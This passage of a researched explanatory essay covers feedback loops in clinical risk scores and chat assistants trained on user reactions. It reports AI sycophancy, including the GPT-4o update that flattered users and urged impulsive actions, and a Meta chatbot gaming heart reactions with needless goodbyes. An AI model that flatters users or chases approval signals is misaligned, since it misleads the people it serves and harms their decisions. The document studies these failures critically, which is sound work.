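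A useful model can also appear to be failing. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people would have heart attacks without treatment. A hospital starts giving the high-risk group a preventive drug, and their heart attacks fall to 15. The model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. If the hospital withdrew the model for poor accuracy, the 25 heart attacks that the drug had prevented would return.

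In this setting, one can work out what a change in the AUC means from what doctors did before:

| Predicted outcome | Before the model, doctors treated | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, with treatment for those with the best prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival, with treatment for those with the best prospects | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack, with treatment for those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
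| Heart attack, with treatment for those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The table is meant for checking models that hospitals introduced without a proper trial. It is less reliable where doctors already treated some patients and not others, which is usually the case.

Hospitals can also check calibration, which means that predicted rates match observed ones. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours but only 20% of those patients now survive, so this check shows that something has changed. But calibration also fails in the heart-attack example, where the change is good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment has no effect, so a well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful.

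Retraining would remove even this warning. A radiotherapy model trained on the new records would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and match the data perfectly, and doctors using it would continue to withhold treatment from those patients. As a safeguard, the team prefers a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers and compares outcomes for all patients of those with and without it.

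### Retraining on prevented deaths

If treatment prevents the predicted event, retraining can make the advice unstable. Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with a pattern of symptoms that carries a 40% risk of death under ordinary care. The score alerts doctors when the predicted risk is above 30%, and the extra care halves the number of deaths. Engineers retrain it each year on the previous year's patients:

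| Year | Predicted risk | Do doctors get an alert? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 400 |

The 20% prediction is correct for patients who get the extra care, but the hospital misreads it as the risk without that care. In the monitoring figures, the 200 people whom the alerts saved in the first year look like false alarms. Xie and colleagues also warn about this confusion.

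*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Fybish and Susnjak, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) reviews this problem. It describes a negative feedback loop, in which successful treatment makes a model look inaccurate, and a positive one, in which treatment decisions make the model's forecast come true. For example, a model may predict death and lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If the prediction is wrong, the error is particularly hard to find, because the patient dies as predicted and nobody learns whether treatment would have worked. According to the review, few intensive-care models have improved the outcomes that matter to patients, despite extensive research. It recommends that developers account for the effects of treatment from the start.

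#### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated how retraining could affect intensive-care models. They divided real hospital records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and assumed that doctors used it in the next. To represent successful alerts, they changed a share of the correctly predicted deaths into survivals. They also changed 1% of the correctly predicted survivals into deaths, to represent patients whom doctors neglected because the model rated them safe. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

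Each model's alert threshold was set to catch 90% of deaths. When alerts prevented 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. That would raise the number of false alarms from 560 to 730 among 1,000 patients who would survive. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48, or to 0.41 when alerts prevented half of the deaths. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

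The average is the safer figure, because results varied a lot from one period to the next. Some of the loss may also come from the simulated neglect. A few deaths among patients with low scores force engineers to lower the threshold, which produces many more false alarms. However, Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impaired the models even with little or no neglect.

One model can also affect the data used to train another. Kidney injury often precedes death in intensive care, so a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury will also prevent some deaths. A new mortality model was trained on records from a period when such a kidney model was assumed to be in use. Its specificity was 0.58 if the kidney model had been effective in 5% of the relevant cases and 0.54 if it had been effective in half, compared with 0.63 without the kidney model. This time the new model tended to overestimate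 risk, so a hospital cannot apply one standard correction to every score.

When doctors used both models at once, acting on one prediction could make the other out of date. At the highest level of use in the simulation, the share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death.

Vaid and colleagues tried removing patients whose treatment a prediction had changed, and tried adding a column to mark them, but neither fully restored performance. Removal also discards many of the highest-risk cases, which are the most useful for training. Both remedies require hospitals to record when a doctor acts on a prediction, and the researchers recommend that hospitals start doing so immediately. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), they also advise developers to simulate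 their retraining plans at each hospital where they intend to use a model. That seems sensible, since the size of the damage depends on how often doctors follow the alerts and how well the treatment works, both of which the researchers had to assume in their simulation.

### Who goes without the score

A randomised holdout could stop the alternating predictions in the four-year example. Doctors would treat the holdout patients as usual, with every treatment available, but would not see their scores. Engineers would then retrain the model only on these patients. The holdout death rate would stay at 40%, so doctors would keep receiving alerts about other patients.

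Using a holdout also causes deaths. If the hospital held out 5% of the 1,000 patients, 50 people a year would go without alerts and about ten more of them would die. Retraining without a holdout causes 200 extra deaths every second year, an average of 100 a year. The holdout is far less harmful overall, but its harm falls on patients the hospital selected, who may never benefit from the better score. In this example, the hospital could avoid both losses by not retraining, as long as nothing else about its patients or treatments changed.

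*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines when such a trade is acceptable. Drug trials are usually justified by equipoise, which means that doctors are unsure which option is better. Equipoise rarely justifies a holdout, because doctors are no longer unsure once a score has been shown to help, and a hospital has no reason to use a score that does not help. The exception is when a hospital first introduces a score. Introducing it gradually, to clinics in random order, could therefore provide data unaffected by the score when the ethical objection is weakest. Researchers in Wales used this kind of staggered design to test a score for emergency admissions.

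Hospitals can choose the holdout patients in different ways:

| Holdout | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients, without asking them | Represents all patients | They may assume that their doctor has a score |
| All patients at randomly chosen clinics | Everyone at a clinic gets the same care | Care differs between areas, and a few clinics may be unrepresentative |
| Volunteers | They have agreed to go without | They may differ from other patients, which makes the new score less accurate |

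Asking for consent respects patients' choices but can make the data less useful for everyone, including groups who rarely volunteer. Chislett and colleagues do not think consent is enough, because a doctor must still protect a consenting patient from serious harm.

Chislett and colleagues compare two real scores. SPARRA estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year for people in Scotland, and GPs can look it up when they plan care. They consider withholding it from a holdout group potentially defensible, because a missing score is unlikely to cause immediate harm when the GP has other information and time to act. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff to possible sepsis. Withholding those alerts could lead to a missed diagnosis within hours, and the patients are often too ill to give meaningful consent. Chislett and colleagues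 say a holdout there would grossly violate research ethics, with or without consent.

This leaves a difficulty for the most important scores, because patients who go without one could lose the most, and so could everyone else if the score is inaccurate. The main alternative is to record which predictions changed which treatments and estimate what the risk would have been without those changes. Chislett and colleagues doubt that most British healthcare settings can yet collect the necessary data. Until they can, a hospital with a sepsis alert should probably be slow to retrain it on patients the alert has helped. It should also test any new version against the old one before replacing it.

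Even an ideal holdout removes only the score's influence on the logged outcomes. If engineers had retrained the US cost score on a random group of patients who had never been scored, it would still have predicted costs, and Black patients would still have needed to be sicker than white patients to get help.

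## Chat assistants trained on user reactions

A chat assistant can get a reaction within seconds, usually before the user has acted on its advice. Someone who asks whether to confront a colleague rates the reply first and talks to the colleague later, so the log doesn't include how that talk went. Agreement is pleasant immediately, while any harm it causes tends to come later. An assistant trained on quick reactions may therefore learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them more than is justified.

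### Turning hearts into a reward

At Meta, Han and colleagues had to use rare heart reactions to score any reply the chatbot might write. Their reward model, a small language model, estimates the chance that a reply will get a heart, based on the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. This applies the direct method of off-policy evaluation to text.

In the next stage, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each prompt. The reward model scored them, and training made the highest-scoring reply more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot close to its original behaviour.

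Most users probably never think of reacting, but the reward model still predicted heart reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions. The model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to a chatbot that has refused their request. Removing such cases from the data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward.

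### Three weights on the same signal

The researchers compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three, and their scores came from reward models trained on expert annotators' judgements. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
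|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. This increase is too large to attribute to chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain, particularly because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

In a reward model of this type, a 0.25-point loss of helpfulness means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply roughly 56% of the time.

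The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But users often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version that gave hearts the most weight began to say goodbye for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question. Asking fewer questions could matter a good deal for advice, because a question about what happened earlier can improve the later answer without earning a heart.

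The evidence that hearts reflect long-term value is weak. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active between days 8 and 14. An extra ten percentage points of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, after adjusting for first-day activity. Like the correlation for Thumbtack's notifications, this one compares users rather than versions of the product. People who already like a chatbot probably both give hearts and come back. Even if hearts caused people to return, the 28% rise is only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02% at the same rate.

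### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

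Before the launch, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good metrics, and it released the update.

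The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs ratings can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so in general. OpenAI published no comparison in which only the thumbs signal changed, so the episode can't show how much of the problem came from training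 on reactions.

OpenAI's failed update is better evidence about how to test such a system. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, so the test was a poor independent check. OpenAI's choice to trust the metrics over testers' vague impression also fits the quantification fixation seen in experiments. Still, one failure doesn't show how often testers' doubts are right, and OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of earlier updates that felt slightly off but turned out fine.

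OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems in areas such as deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes run an opt-in trial before release. The company had noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

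### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They consider a user who states a false belief, and a model that either agrees or corrects it. Ideal training on a reward r turns the original policy π₀ into

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y))

Here x is the conversation, y is a reply, and β is how strongly training favours replies with a high reward r. Agreement increases exactly when the average of e^(β · r) is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones.

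The reward itself comes from people who compare pairs of replies. Suppose they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If all agreeing replies earn the same reward, and so do all correcting ones, the standard model of such comparisons gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before · 1.5^β

A model that originally agreed with the false belief 30% of the time will agree with it 39% of the time after training with β = 1, and 76% with β = 5. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. If the original model never agrees with the belief, the trained model won't either.

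Harder training can turn a fall in agreement into a rise. Suppose every correcting reply earns a reward of 1, while nine-tenths of agreeing replies earn 0 and the most charming tenth earn 4. Agreeing replies average only 0.4, and gentle training with β = 0.25 lowers agreement from 30% to 28%. With β = 1, agreement rises to 50% because training gives much more weight to the few charming replies. A team that tested for sycophancy only after gentle training would have found that it had decreased.

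To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the best-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

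Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the 60% example, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the raters' preference and keeps agreement at 30%. They prove that a penalty of this form prevents the increase in agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible. But it requires a reliable way to detect agreement and someone who knows that the belief is false, and in a dispute between friends there is often no such person.

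They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, but they did not test this. The conjecture matters for training on hearts and thumbs ratings, which always come from that person.

#### How much raters favour agreement

Agreeing with the user is often correct, and a useful measure has to allow for that. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets in which people chose between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

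The results are less reassuring for false claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own questions, the gap for these claims was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, it was −2.3 points. This difference fits the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own messages, although the datasets differ in many other ways. It still suggests that a team can reduce the bias by changing who rates the replies and how it asks them.

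### Ratings in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. In 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, the most common severe form was a risk of false beliefs, found in about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

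The researchers then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Conversations with any of the three kinds of disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it or that "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of such harm were rated well below average. But users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, and most of them expressed no regret.

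A rating can reflect a harm that appears later if the user notices it and returns to the same conversation, but many users will do neither. Those who stop using the assistant leave no further ratings, which creates the same dropout bias that distorts satisfaction surveys.

The comparison has limits. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. The classifier, itself a version of Claude, mostly measured the potential for harm. Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the models or the users had changed. The rise may have happened because better models made fewer basic mistakes, so complaints about those mistakes made up a smaller share of the log.

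Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of reward model that developers use in training, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. This did not much change the share of disempowering replies. The preference model was thus safer than the raw ratings would suggest, but it did not correct the problem.

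### An experiment on personal conflicts

Random assignment gives firmer evidence. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers' 2025 preprint explains that both chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions. One set told it to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other told it to treat them as unjustified. Compared with people who got the disapproving version, those who got the agreeing version gave these answers:

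| Answer after the conversation | Difference |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rating of the replies' quality | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | 13% higher |

An advisor would learn to agree with users if it were trained on their quality ratings or repeat use, but to disagree if it were trained on their willingness to repair the relationship.

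The experiment had no neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. The disapproving chatbot told people they were wrong in disputes where nobody had established who was right, so some of the extra willingness to apologise may have been misplaced. The researchers measured people's intentions straight after the chat, not what they did later.

Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, partly address the second problem. Participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes posted to an online forum, whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply that agreed with the participants lowered their willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. Neither making the reply warmer or more neutral nor telling people whether a human or an AI had written it made a significant difference to these judgements. The finding about style is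 mildly reassuring about the cheerful tone of Meta's chatbot, but it means a company can't fix sycophancy by making its assistant sound less friendly.

Deployed models agree too readily with users. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In forum disputes where the community had judged the writer in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

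### Practice scores and exam scores

In school mathematics, the later outcome is easy to measure. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised, then tested everyone without it. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, puts the number of students at nearly a thousand, across three grades. One group used an ordinary chatbot. Another used a tutor that gave hints but not answers. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports these results:

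| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% more | About the same |

Ranked by practice scores, the tutor would come first, the ordinary chatbot second and no AI last. On the test, the ordinary chatbot came last. A school that chose by practice scores would avoid the worst option if the tutor were available, but if it had to choose between the ordinary chatbot and no AI, it would wrongly choose the chatbot. Bastani and colleagues think students used the chatbot as a crutch.

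The experiment tests the metric without training either chatbot on the practice scores. A company that did train on them could make its chatbot worse.

### The case for user feedback

Users know things that annotators do not, such as whether a suggested repair worked or a recipe suited the family. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators follow researchers' guidelines, while chatbot users have their own goals and values. OpenAI still described thumbs data as often useful after its failed update, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users also rated conversations with Claude lower when they saw that the advice had led them to do something they regretted.

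Replacing users with an AI judge would not be a reliable fix, because the judge can be biased too. Many developers use language models as judges, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that these can reward agreement even when their instructions sound harmless. Under one automatically written set of criteria for "supportiveness", replies lost marks for challenging the user's position. The researchers also trained a small model on criteria for 20 values that they chose because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the criteria emphasised the value, and in 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

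Another objection, on principle, is that a company that overrules its users' ratings is deciding what is good for them, and it may be wrong. This is a strong argument for giving reactions some weight and for letting people choose a blunter or gentler assistant. It is a weaker argument for using immediate reactions alone, because the users who later regretted sending a message were also expressing a preference.

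### Practice in late 2026

According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often add training data generated from written principles for the model's behaviour, but human feedback remains central. Companies rarely publish how much weight they give to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or similar signals, so outsiders can't tell how much the lessons of 2025 have changed training.

The resulting models vary widely in sycophancy. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported that 14 models gave unjustified agreement between 0.2% and 48% of the time on prompts designed to invite it. All 14 predate the strongest models now available, but the lowest rates show that a capable assistant need not be sycophantic. Adding a short profile of the user before the question made every model agree more often, by 7 percentage points on average and 21 at most. A team whose assistant remembers its users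 should therefore test it with memory switched on.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and tested on delayed outcomes, such as regret or progress towards a goal. Users could choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them, and could always overrule it. They have not tested this proposal in a trial, and they acknowledge that delayed outcomes are hard to turn into a training signal because they are sparse and noisy, and it is difficult to tell which reply caused them.

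Delayed outcomes are easier to use for checking a new version than for training it. Suppose a company asks a random sample of users, a week after they sought advice, whether they are glad they followed it. By the usual statistical standards, about 350 answers per version are enough to tell 60% from 70%. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% in the share of the assistant's replies that get a heart reaction takes about 1.6 million replies per version. The second change is smaller, which accounts for part of the difference, and the company would also have to follow up with some of the people who don't answer the survey.
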